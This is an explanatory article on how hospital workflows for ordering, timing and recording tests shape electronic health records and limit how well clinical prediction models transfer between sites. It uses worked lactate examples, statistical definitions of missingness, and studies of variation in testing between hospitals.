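# How local clinical workflows shape electronic health records and limit the transfer of prediction models

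## How care at a hospital becomes data in its records

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital or clinic's digital file of what its staff observed, ordered and did for a patient. It contains laboratory results, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, medications, diagnosis and procedure codes, images and written notes, most of them with a time and an author. Hospitals keep these records to treat patients and to bill for the treatment. Researchers later began using them too, because they cover the ordinary care of millions of patients whom no study would enrol. Much of this research consists of training prediction models, programs that use a patient's data to estimate a risk, such as dying in hospital or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

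Ordinary care, unlike a clinical trial, has no protocol that fixes when each patient comes in and what the staff measure. Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, split this process into two stages. First a patient comes in, at a time that depends largely on how ill they are, and then a clinician decides whether to do a particular test at that visit. Most visits don't include a given test. In All of Us, a large US research programme that collects health records, even patients with at least one blood glucose result had glucose measured at a median of only 9.1% of their outpatient visits.

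The observation process is the chain of decisions about what to measure, when, how often, and whether to write it down. It takes place within the clinical workflow, the routines by which a site orders tests, records observations and moves patients through care. A site here means a place at a particular time. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) use the word this way in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* because a model can also fail years later at the hospital where it was trained.

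### One blood test, from suspicion to storage

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis. Suppose a patient on an ordinary ward becomes confused and starts breathing fast, and a nurse notices and calls a doctor. How soon the nurse notices depends on how many patients each nurse has and how often the ward does its checks, so local routine shapes the data before anyone orders a test. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a laboratory value exists only because a clinician, working under local protocol, staffing and judgment, thought the test worth ordering at that moment. Lasko and colleagues add the influence of circumstance, such as which clinical team got the patient.

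The doctor then types an order, and the order-entry system records the time, which can be later than the time of the decision. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) lists this delay among the things that shift the timing of record data, along with whether the laboratory offers the test in the evening or at weekends. Many hospitals also have ready-made order sets for suspected sepsis, which include lactate with a dozen other tests whether or not the doctor had lactate in mind.

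Some ordered blood tests never produce a result because the patient dies, goes home or moves to comfort care before anyone draws the blood. When a nurse does take the sample, the time may depend more on the ward's collection round than on the patient's condition.

A laboratory result depends slightly on the instrument and reagents, and the "high" or "low" flag beside it depends on the reference range the laboratory has adopted. Automation affects how fast the result comes back. Hospitals commonly identify tests with LOINC, a standard coding system, but Lasko and colleagues point out that two institutions may use different LOINC codes for clinically equivalent tests. A model treats the same test under another code as a different test. Lasko and colleagues also note that units can vary, or be wrong, even within one dataset.

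Finally, the result is stored and gets a second timestamp. According to the documentation of MIMIC, a public database built from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the column *charttime* usually records when the specimen was taken, while *storetime* records when the laboratory system made the result available, often much later. A researcher who uses *charttime* to place lactate results in time gives a model results that doctors did not yet have. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how software then copies laboratory results from the hospital-wide record into the bedside system of the intensive care units (ICUs), a data warehouse collects the data from both, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removes identifying details and rearranges the data into tables.

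### Vital signs, codes and notes

Nurses using paper charts divided the day into hourly blocks. *Time types*, a page of the MIMIC database's documentation, traces this habit into electronic records, where a reading taken at 04:23 is often entered as 04:00. Staff also have to validate a reading before the system stores it. By contrast, HiRID, a public ICU database from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, has an entry every two minutes. Treatment also affects how often staff take readings. Johnson and colleagues plot the temperature readings of a patient admitted with a cardiac arrest, which cluster at the start of the ICU stay. Staff took these frequent readings because they were deliberately controlling the patient's temperature, not because of a fever.

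At Beth Israel Deaconess, trained staff read the signed notes after the fact and assign diagnosis codes for billing, up to 39 per stay. Johnson and colleagues advise caution about the order of those codes, since the billing department has little incentive to rank them by medical importance. Agniel and colleagues observe that the date on a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. They add that reimbursement rules may influence the billing code for a visit more than the patient's reason for coming does.

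Clinicians write notes in a hurry, often using stock phrases or copying earlier text. As a result, notes can be wrong even though they look like the most direct account of the patient. In one database, 2% of patients missing an eye had a note containing "PERRLA", shorthand for a normal examination of both eyes. *Why Learning From Electronic Health Records Is So Appealing* (Shaywitz, 2020) takes this example from *Next-generation phenotyping of electronic health records* (Hripcsak and Albers, 2013), a review of attempts to work out from records which conditions patients have.

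George Hripcsak and David Albers, informatics researchers at Columbia University, concluded from cases like these that the record measures the patient only indirectly. They called it "a reflection of the recording process inherent in healthcare with noise and feedback loops". For example, a high lactate result prompts the doctor to give fluids and repeat the test, so one entry affects both the next value and the chance that there will be one. Hripcsak and Albers advised studying the record "as an object of interest in itself". Agniel and colleagues build on this view but object to treating the effects of care processes as noise or poor data quality, because the timing of an order carries information about what the clinician was thinking. The two positions are compatible, since a record that measures the patient's body poorly can still be a rather good measure of how worried the staff were.

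Statisticians have a name for the second kind of measurement. Informative presence means that the making of a measurement, or its absence, says something about the patient. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, illustrate it with two people's blood pressure. One has a single reading, taken when the pressure was at its peak. The other has no readings at all, and the pressure was normal throughout, so nobody saw a need to check. (Usage varies. Sisk and colleagues keep a separate term, informative observation, for the timing and frequency of repeated measurements, while Yang and colleagues use that term for the decision to test at a visit.)

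### One patient at two hospitals

A hypothetical woman with pneumonia would have the same illness and receive the same treatment at either of two hospitals. Hospital A measures lactate when a clinician suspects trouble. Hospital B's protocol requires a lactate test for every patient with pneumonia on arrival and every six hours after that. Her lactate rises above the usual upper limit of about 2 mmol/L around the twelfth hour, when she also begins to look unwell.

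| | Lactate in her blood (mmol/L) | Record at Hospital A (tests on suspicion) | Record at Hospital B (tests by protocol) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 1.4 | blank | 1.4 |
| Hour 6 | 1.9 | blank | 1.9 |
| Hour 12 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hour 18 | 2.2 | blank | 2.2 |
| Number of results by hour 20 | | 1 | 4 |
| Average of those results | | 3.1 | 2.15 |
| Hours since last result, at hour 20 | | 8 | 2 |

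The same woman would look sicker at Hospital A if judged by the average of her results, but sicker at Hospital B if judged by the number of them. Staff at Hospital A order the test when they are worried, so a missing result is mildly good news. Hospital B runs the test every six hours, so a missing result probably means that something went wrong with the sample. Real hospitals fall somewhere between these two, and researchers have measured differences among them.

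The blanks at Hospital A also differ from missing data in the everyday sense, because no result ever existed to be lost. The patient's blood contained lactate at hour 6, but nobody drew a specimen or ran an assay. Shahin and colleagues call such a value "structurally undefined", as distinct from one that a laboratory produced and the database failed to keep. Most statistical methods for missing data are designed for lost values.

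### What a prediction model takes in

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. Training adjusts the model's weights until its estimates fit the outcomes of past patients. Its inputs include fixed facts, such as age and sex; physiological values, which are measured results such as the 3.1 in the table; and observation features, which describe whether, when or how often staff measured something. The bottom three rows of the table would be observation features if the average were left out.

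Most models need a value for every variable, but patient records have many gaps. Nearly every ICU stay in MIMIC-IV has at least one heart rate, because Johnson and colleagues required this of 99% of stays before releasing the data. Measurements can be much sparser outside intensive care and routine panels. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) covers 707 patients at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist, more than 99% of whom had no result for C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation. The study attributes such gaps to clinical judgment, since these tests are not part of routine screening and a doctor has to choose to order them.

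The simplest remedy is to fill in a number. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which deals with predicting bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters in large veins), tried fixed values, regression on the patient's other data, and two more elaborate statistical schemes. It also tried adding missingness flags, extra inputs that record whether the value was absent. In a basic risk model the flag enters like this:

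ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γR

Here p is the predicted risk, X is the lactate value (real or filled in), Z is something known for everyone, such as age, and R is 1 if there was no lactate result and 0 if there was. Training sets the weights β₀, β₁, β₂ and γ. If γ is −0.7, a missing result multiplies the patient's odds of the outcome by e^(−0.7), or about one half, whatever value is filled in for X. That might be a reasonable adjustment at Hospital A. At Hospital B, the same model would roughly halve a patient's odds because a sample was spoiled.

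A modeller can replace R, the flag for whether lactate was measured, with the number of lactate tests in the past day, or add the hours since the last test. Some methods move an old result closer to an average as time passes. Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on using informative presence in prediction and found that 24 used flags or summaries such as counts. They generally favour the practice but caution that models with such inputs may not transfer to places with different measurement habits.

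Leaving out the flags does not necessarily remove the information about who was tested. Analysts often code an unmeasured lactate as −1, a value that no laboratory could return. Shahin and colleagues point out that the lactate column then contains the full ordering decision, because it shows who had the test. Filling in the average has a similar but weaker effect, because a flexible model can detect a number that occurs unusually often.

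### How to read the scores

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, suppose a model gives five patients risks of death of 80%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the patients at 80% and 30% die. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

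Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing all five risks above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but the model now gives a patient who died a risk of 3%. Calibration is also especially sensitive to how common the outcome is, which varies from site to site, as Lasko and colleagues note.

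Log loss combines the two concerns. Each patient's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A death scores 0.22 if the model put its probability at 80%, 1.20 at 30%, and 4.61 at 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Log loss is the average of these scores, and lower is better. For the five patients it is 0.45, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% for every patient. After the division by ten, it is 1.22.

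### MIMIC and eICU

Researchers can calculate any of these scores on patients held out from training, but if those patients come from the same hospital, the same routines shaped the training and test records. Transfer means using a model at a site other than the one where it was trained, and external validation means testing a finished model on data from a site that took no part in its training. Both require records from more than one site, and hospitals rarely share them.

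Much of the research has therefore used two public databases. MIMIC comes from one hospital. Its fourth version, in the release that Johnson and colleagues describe, covers 431,231 hospital stays between 2008 and 2019, including 73,181 in intensive care. Patients died in the hospital in 11.6% of the intensive care admissions. Chen's *Association of Albumin–Bilirubin (ALBI) Grade With 28-Day All-Cause Mortality* describes a later release that extends to 2022. The eICU Collaborative Research Database has 200,859 stays in intensive care and step-down units (wards one level below intensive care) at 208 hospitals across the continental United States. Testing a MIMIC-trained model on eICU shows how it performs on records shaped by the routines of many hospitals it was not trained on.

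Researchers can also treat different periods in MIMIC as separate sites. Between 2014 and 2016, Beth Israel Deaconess introduced barcode scanning of the patient's wristband and the medication at each dose, so the same drug was recorded differently in 2012 and 2018. The curators shift every patient's dates to protect privacy, but they added a column with the approximate years of admission so that researchers could study how practice changed.

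## Why a model learns local routine and why this can fail elsewhere

Prediction models failed at new hospitals long before most records were electronic. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it later failed on patients from elsewhere. Other researchers tried the approach on data from three sites and blamed differences in how often a given symptom occurred with a given disease. Twenty years later Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic program built at one site could work at others. Lasko and colleagues, who recount this history, argue that researchers should normally expect a model to fail at a new site. A hospital's peculiarities can affect a model only through the data, so every such failure results from a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

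### From the disease to the record

Their argument starts with a short causal chain: causes produce a disease, and the disease produces effects. Their example is a heart attack.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a heart attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | Site, a hospital in a given period | |
| C | Causes and risk factors | Narrowed arteries, a clot |
| Z | The disease itself | Sudden death of heart muscle |
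| E | Effects | Chest pain, cardiac enzymes in the blood |
| O | Observations in the record | Test results, images, codes, notes |
| S | Decisions about what to observe and when | Whether and when to order a cardiac blood test |
| Y | The target that the model predicts | A yes/no label for heart attack |

A clot that blocks a coronary artery kills heart muscle wherever the patient lives. But hospitals differ in how many of their patients have clots, because diet, exercise, genes and medication vary from place to place. The place (T) therefore affects these factors (C), and through them how common the disease and its effects are.

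The record contains none of these directly. Doctors cannot watch heart muscle die in ordinary care, for example. The record contains observations, which the site affects in two ways. Local instruments, reagents, personnel and financial incentives influence how a bodily quantity is recorded. The decisions S determine which entries exist, and when. Lasko and colleagues let S depend on the site, the causes, the effects and earlier observations, which covers nearly everything a doctor might react to.

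A prediction model estimates P(Y | O), the probability of the target given the record. Suppose the record contains an order for a cardiac blood test. A doctor may have ordered it after seeing a grey, sweating patient, or the emergency department may order it for everyone over fifty with chest discomfort. Which explanation is more likely depends on the hospital, and so does the probability of a heart attack given the order. If T is the hospital, P(Y | O, T = A) differs from P(Y | O, T = B), and a model trained at Hospital A has learned the first.

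Suppose the model could take in the true causes (C) and effects (E) of the disease (Y). Once the state of the arteries and the enzymes in the blood are known, the name of the hospital adds nothing about whether heart muscle is dying, because in this graph the site (T) affects the disease only through its causes. So P(Y | C, E, T) = P(Y | C, E), and a model of that quantity would be right at any site. Conditioning on C and E blocks the influence of T, but conditioning on O does not, because T acts on O both directly and through S.

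This holds only if the site has no direct effect on the target. That seems reasonable when the target is dying heart muscle, but much less so when it is death within 30 days, because hospitals treat patients differently. Local decisions can even determine whether a patient's outcome is known. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies intensive care outcomes that depend on a laboratory test such as troponin, which are known only if a clinician ordered the test within a set window. Correcting only for differences in patients between hospitals, or only for the missing outcomes, can give a misleading estimate of how a model will perform at a new hospital.

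### A lactate order at two hospitals

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose again that Hospital A tests lactate mostly on suspicion and Hospital B mostly by routine. Each has 1,000 patients, 100 of them severely ill. Hospital A orders lactate for 60% of the severely ill and 5% of the others, while Hospital B orders it for 95% and 80%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
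| Severely ill patients with an order | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other patients with an order | 45 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Chance of severe illness given an order | 60/105 = 57% | 95/815 = 12% |
| Chance of severe illness given no order | 40/895 = 4.5% | 5/185 = 2.7% |
| AUROC of the order flag alone | 0.775 | 0.575 |

To calculate the AUROC, we pair each severely ill patient with each patient who isn't severely ill. At Hospital A, only the severely ill patient has an order in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of pairs. In another 41%, both patients or neither has one, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.57 + 0.205 = 0.775. At Hospital B, the same calculation gives 0.19 + 0.385 = 0.575, not much better than guessing.

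A model trained at Hospital A on this flag alone predicts a 57% risk for patients with an order and 4.5% for those without. At Hospital B, it predicts about 474 severely ill patients when there are 100. Its log loss is 0.24 at Hospital A and 0.69 at Hospital B, where predicting a 10% risk for everyone would give 0.33. Hospital B could fix the calibration by replacing 57% with 12% and 4.5% with 2.7%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.575 because an order there barely distinguishes severely ill patients from the others.

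Deleting the flag and keeping only the lactate results does not solve this, because selective ordering also affects the recorded results. Suppose that lactate averages 4.0 mmol/L in severely ill patients and 1.5 in the others, and that ordering depends only on whether a patient is severely ill. The average over all 1,000 patients is then 1.75 at both hospitals, but the average recorded result is 2.9 at Hospital A and 1.8 at Hospital B.

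The meaning of an individual result also changes. Suppose 80% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others have a lactate above 2. Among patients with a recorded result above 2, about 91% are severely ill at Hospital A and 51% at Hospital B. The assay and the biology are the same at both hospitals, but the percentages differ because the hospitals test different patients.

In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) formally define this situation, in which only the observation process changes. The patients stay the same, as does the relation between their true condition and the outcome, but the distribution of recorded values shifts, and so does the relation between those values and outcomes. They object to the common practice of discarding observation features to make a model transfer better, for which they found little evidence.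 When they tested models on weekday and weekend admissions at one hospital, those that ignored the observation process did worse.

### Doctors use such cues too

Training rewards any pattern that improves the prediction, and the data don't label patterns as disease or routine. For this reason, Lasko and colleagues disagree with researchers who call patterns of this kind shortcuts and regard a model that uses them as cheating. A powerful enough model can learn what it means for the prediction that a particular machine took the X-ray, or that a particular physician ordered the test at a weekend. With data from several hospitals, it can infer which one a patient is in and use that.

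Human experts use similar information. A radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. Lasko and colleagues see no reason to keep a model from using such context if it can infer it.

This is a good reply to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't help with transfer. A radiologist who changes jobs can learn that the new hospital X-rays everyone on admission, but a model with fixed weights will still treat an X-ray order at Hospital B as a sign that a doctor is worried, as it was at Hospital A.

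### Why the observation process is hard to model

Correcting for ordering rates would be simple arithmetic if the rates in the table were known for every hospital and every kind of patient, but ordering decisions also depend on things nobody writes down, such as how the patient looked or what a relative said. A missing result can therefore have opposite meanings. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, describes a general practice where a missing cholesterol result is a good sign, because the doctor probably saw no need for the test. In the group studied in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, a missing cholesterol panel may instead mean that the patient has lost touch with preventive care, so it is weak evidence of low risk.

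Patients are also selected in two steps, because clinicians can test only those who come in. Yang and colleagues point out that the same unrecorded traits can influence whether a patient visits, whether they are tested and what the result is. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, since the sickest patients may come more often or, if they have poor access to care, less often. Yang and colleagues compared 20 existing statistical approaches in simulations. Methods that corrected for irregular visits but assumed a test at every visit could have larger errors than methods that corrected for nothing, because they treated distortions caused by the choice of tests as if visits had caused them.

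Routines also change. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* examines US hospitals before and after a performance measure for sepsis care began in late 2015. Lactate testing within 24 hours of suspected sepsis rose from 55.1% of patients in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017, but the study found no change in the underlying trend when the measure took effect. A model trained on 2013 data would have been applied to a different testing routine by 2017, and no single date would have marked when to update it.

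Another dataset shows the opposite trend. *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis* reports that lactate status was unavailable for 32.9% of sepsis stays in 2018 and 50.4% in 2025. The data have no hospital identifiers, so we cannot tell whether doctors tested less or different hospitals contributed records.

Clerical changes can have the same effect as medical ones. If managers required nurses to tick a box for every routine check, the ticks would stop indicating concern, as *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* points out. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider in the United States whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although 75.7% to 90.3% of adults in the region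 had received at least one dose. Many had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise abruptly without any change in the patients.

A model's output can change the test-ordering patterns it learned from. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital where lactate testing rose significantly after electronic screening replaced a manual search for signs of sepsis. This was a before-and-after comparison within a wider sepsis programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to the rise. A lactate test ordered in response to an alert is no longer independent evidence that a clinician suspected sepsis.

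Groenwold calls a related loop the curse of knowing. Once doctors learn that a model treats the presence of a test as a warning sign, they may order the test for different reasons. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with one measurable predictor, missing for about half of them, and one unrecorded factor that influenced both the outcome and the decision to measure the predictor. While measuring habits stayed the same, a model with a flag for missing values had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model trained and tested with no missing values, because the flag carried some information about the unrecorded factor. When values were instead missing by chance, the AUROC of the model with the flag fell to 0.541. When everyone had the measurement, its AUROC was 0.663, but it overestimated risk by about ten percentage points on average. These results come from one artificial dataset, so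 the sizes of the differences can't be generalized.

### What the data alone cannot settle

Statisticians sort missing values by why they are missing. In the table, R is 1 for a patient with no lactate result. The missing value is the patient's blood lactate level, which exists whether or not anyone measures it.

| Mechanism | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | The chance that R = 1 does not depend on any value, recorded or missing | A technician forgets to enter results |
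| Missing at random | Among patients with identical recorded data, the chance that R = 1 does not depend on the missing values | The ward tests everyone with a recorded heart rate above 110 and nobody else |
| Missing not at random | Among patients with identical recorded data, the chance that R = 1 still depends on the missing values | A nurse sees mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, and asks for the test but never writes down why |

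*Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of the forgetful technician. The name of the second category, "missing at random", misleads many readers because testing on that ward is not random. The term means that the reason for testing is in the record, so an analyst can account for it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a change of routine is fairly harmless in the first two cases if the data include flags and always record the reason for testing, because the probability of the outcome given the recorded values and flags then stays the same at both sites. This can fail when the flags are absent, as with vaccination, where a blank could mean either "no" or "unknown". Even chance omissions can then make a model less accurate than always predicting the average. In one of their examples, two inputs push the prediction in opposite directions and largely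 cancel out, and the new site never records one of them. With weights of 3 and 1, the model's average squared error there is 10, compared with 2 for always predicting the average.

Selective ordering usually belongs in the third category, and how far it departs from the second can't be measured from the data. At Hospital A, 895 patients have no lactate result, and the record would look the same whether their average level was 1.2 or 2.2. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, note that in such cases an analyst has to model the missingness mechanism explicitly but can't check the model in practice, because the check requires the missing values.

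They also note that a model might estimate the probability of the outcome given the recorded values alone, or given both those values and which values are missing. In their example, an emergency department predicts brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. A patient who can answer the question is less likely to have a brain injury, whatever the answer is.

A model can learn the second quantity for any missingness mechanism, because recorded values always come with their pattern. Predictions based on it are also at least as accurate as those based on the first, as long as the local routine doesn't change. The first quantity would transfer better, because a missingness shift would not change it. But it is harder to learn from records, because estimating it requires assumptions about the patients whose values are missing. In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, standard methods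 failed to recover it in two of the three scenarios with values missing not at random.

Comparing hospitals doesn't remove the difficulty. Shahin and colleagues imagine two hospital systems where a lactate-based model flags patients as high risk. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die at the first system and 77.3% at the second, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. One possible explanation is that 30% of patients at the first system have sepsis, compared with 70% at the second, so a flagged patient at the second is more likely to have it. Under this explanation, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it die at both systems, and the flag is wrong about sepsis for 10% of patients.

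The other explanation is that the flag is never wrong, and patients in the same condition die more often at the second system because their care differs. Both explanations predict the same numbers of flagged and unflagged deaths and survivors at each system. About 340 flagged patients per system would be enough to detect the gap, but we could not tell which explanation is true even with a million. If the first is true, moving a septic patient between systems makes no difference to the risk of death, whereas if the second is true, it changes that risk by 9.6 percentage points.

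Some additional evidence would settle this. If both systems gave every patient a perfect test for sepsis, we could measure how common sepsis is and how often the flag is wrong at each. Two imperfect tests would also be enough if every patient got both, the tests erred independently, each test had the same error rates at both systems, and the systems differed in how common sepsis is. Randomized changes in ordering would provide a different kind of information. Shahin and colleagues argue that without evidence like this, external validation measures how a model performs in a new place but doesn't explain why.

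### Other causes that look the same

A fall in performance at a new hospital is weak evidence of a workflow effect, because several more mundane causes can also produce it. One is overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data that don't hold in other data. Lasko and colleagues suspect that a noticeable share of reported transfer failures are unrecognized overfitting. Testing a model on held-out patients from the original hospital should reveal overfitting and can expose other weaknesses too. In *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift*, one model trained on eICU data missed deaths in MIMIC at a fixed risk threshold. It had already failed the same way on eICU's own validation data, so the change of hospital hadn't caused the failure.

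Information leaks make a model look better than it is when it is tested on data from its own hospital. For example, a researcher might use data from admission until sepsis began for patients with sepsis, but data from the whole stay for other patients. Signs of an approaching discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, would then appear only in patients without sepsis. The model would lose this advantage at the bedside, where nobody yet knows how the stay will end. Leaks and site effects can also occur together. CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, was first evaluated on data split by image, so the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. Even after this was corrected, the model did poorly at other sites.

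A model can also lose accuracy when one hospital defines sepsis more strictly than another, even if the patients and the ordering of tests are the same. Different codes for the same laboratory test can have a similar effect.

People sometimes use a model for a purpose it was not trained for. Researchers in the 1990s trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with ordinary hospital care, and wanted to use it to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma had survived unusually often because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. They would have been in particular danger if sent home. As in failures of transfer between hospitals, local care practices produced the misleading pattern, but this error would have occurred at the original hospitals too.

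Differing prevalence is the easiest cause to confuse with differing routine, because both change the probability of illness given an order. *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* (2026) addresses label shift, in which only the outcome's prevalence differs between sites. Patients with the outcome have the same distribution of inputs at every site, and so do patients without it.

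The lactate example shows how a change in prevalence differs from a change in ordering practice. At Hospital A, an order multiplies the odds of severe illness by 60%/5% = 12. If a third hospital orders lactate as Hospital A does but only 2% of its patients are severely ill, an order there means a 20% chance of severe illness instead of 57%. The multiplier is still 12 and the AUROC is still 0.775, so changing the model's starting odds fully corrects its predictions. At Hospital B, the multiplier is only 95%/80%, or about 1.2, and adjusting for prevalence cannot restore the lost ranking accuracy.

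This test isn't conclusive in practice. Lasko and colleagues point out that many diseases have subtypes that are easier or harder to predict, and a different mix of them can change the AUROC even if the model orders patients in the same way. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models generally did worse at other hospitals than at their own. Reweighting patients to account for differences in the inputs between hospitals helped little. This suggests that the relation between inputs and readmission also differed, as the causal argument predicts, but unrecorded differences between the patients would have the same effect.

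Lasko and colleagues propose dividing a model into a local part, which infers the patient's condition from the record, and a shared part, which predicts from that condition. This matters most if workflow is a major cause of failure, but they say they know of no experiment measuring how common or how large each cause is. They think many failures come from the way care generates data, but they support this view only with the causal argument and individual examples.

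## How ordering, documentation and care pathways differ between hospitals

Local routines can undermine a model at another hospital only if hospitals differ in how they order tests, keep records and organize care, and those differences affect the model's predictions. Researchers can check whether hospitals differ without using a model, by counting tests at many hospitals or by watching a consultation and then reading what the clinician wrote. Most researchers who did this wanted to improve care or cut waste and did not test prediction models, so their results show how much practice varies but not whether the variation makes a model's predictions worse.

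### Ordering tests

On the general medicine wards of 18 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, staff took 30% of blood samples between 4 and 7 a.m., but the share ranged from 6.9% to 69.4% across hospitals. In *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients*, Colacci, Loffler and colleagues (2026) counted 3.58 million blood draws between 2015 and 2022, excluding intensive care, the emergency department and the first 24 hours of each stay, when blood tests are usually urgent. Patients with an early draw scored slightly worse on a measure of acute illness at admission (a median of 20, compared with 17), but this gap seems far too small to explain the tenfold range. Colacci and colleagues suspect differences in staffing, physicians' habits and local improvement projects, though they could not confirm this. For a model that uses sample times, a 5 a.m. draw may be part of the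 routine collection round at one hospital but reflect a night doctor's concern about the patient at another.

The number of tests also varies between hospitals. *Blood loss due to diagnostic testing in extremely preterm infants* covers 64 neonatal centres in 22 European countries. The median number of laboratory tests per infant in the first two days of life ranged from 6.5 at one centre to 25 at another. Part of this range is probably chance, because only 163 infants had data for both days, fewer than three per centre on average. The study also added up the blood each centre would need to run the same eight tests once, and the total ranged from 2.4 to 14.7 mL. The infants' condition can hardly explain that difference. *Impact of an Educational Intervention on Adherence to Minimum Laboratory Re-testing Intervals* links repeated blood draws to anaemia in some inpatients, so a hospital that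 draws more blood may record lower haemoglobin partly because of the drawing.

A test result is evidence of a doctor's suspicion only if the doctor chose that particular test. *Criteria for Routine Laboratory Blood Tests in Patients Hospitalized in Cardiology Departments* describes 471 patients who had 18,061 tests, or nine per patient per day. Doctors often ordered the tests in fixed panels. About 80% of the tests fell outside the study's criteria for when a test was needed, and only 0.3% of those led to a change in care.

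Choosing Wisely, a campaign by the American Board of Internal Medicine against unnecessary testing, urges doctors not to order routine blood tests for stable inpatients. According to the study of re-testing intervals, doctors often ignore this advice out of habit, for reassurance or because they are short of time. The study also describes a hospital where requests for blood counts varied with how many interns were available. If such a campaign succeeds, doctors will presumably stop testing the least worrying patients first, so the remaining results will come from a sicker group.

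A shortage of blood culture bottles, which are used to detect bacteria in the blood, gave unusually clear evidence that testing can change while patients stay much the same. *Blood culture bottle shortage mitigation efforts* reports that managers at Virginia Commonwealth University's health system, who needed to conserve bottles, messaged all staff on 24 and 25 June 2024 and changed the electronic order screen on 27 June. Staff had been doing 140.4 cultures a day earlier that month, and they did 90.4 a day over the next four weeks, a fall of 36%. Infections are unlikely to have fallen that much in the same few days, and by Lasko and colleagues' definition the hospital had become a new site within a week.

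### Different patients or different practice

Comparisons between places seldom offer such a clean break, so researchers adjust for patient characteristics, which can raise or lower the estimate. *Variation in the use of primary care-led investigations* examines tests that English general practices ordered before a patient's cancer diagnosis. It compares the odds of ordering a blood test at the 97.5th percentile of practices with the odds at the 2.5th. The ratio is e^(3.92σ), where σ is the standard deviation between practices on the log-odds scale after allowing for chance. Adjusting for patients raised σ from 0.37 to 0.47 and the ratio from 4.33 to 6.30, because differences between patients had hidden some of the differences between practices.

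*Temporal trends and practice variation of paediatric diagnostic tests in primary care* compared testing rates across 1,464 UK general practices in 2019. Raw rates ranged from 0 to 2,249 tests per 1,000 child-years (one child-year is one child registered for one year). Adjusting for age, sex and deprivation narrowed the range to 424 to 732. Some of the raw extremes probably came from very small practices. The smallest contributed 11 child-years, so about 25 tests would have put it at the top of the range. Practices still varied a great deal in their use of certain tests, especially a breath test for asthma, while more common tests tended to vary less.

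Adjusting for recorded diagnoses would remove some of the difference in practice that the researchers wanted to measure, because those diagnoses also depend on practice. A hospital that tests more finds more disease, so its patients look sicker in their records.

Some apparent differences between hospitals come from how they count patients. *Analysis of blood culture practices in multicenter university-affiliated hospitals in Korea* reports a survey of laboratory directors at 14 hospitals. The median was 167 blood cultures per 1,000 admitted patients, but the upper quartile was 1,113. The directors reported a median of 241,053 hospitalized patients a year, although more than half of the hospitals had fewer than 1,000 beds. Even a 1,000-bed hospital would need a new patient in every bed every day and a half to admit that many. Some directors probably counted patient-days and others admissions,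 which could explain much of the gap in reported culture rates.

Studying a single disease removes some of the differences between patients. *Informative missingness* (Tan et al., 2023) looked for informative patterns in the missing laboratory results of people admitted with COVID-19 at 15 healthcare systems in three countries. Hospitals may still have admitted these patients at different stages of illness, and a result can also go missing after the laboratory has produced it.

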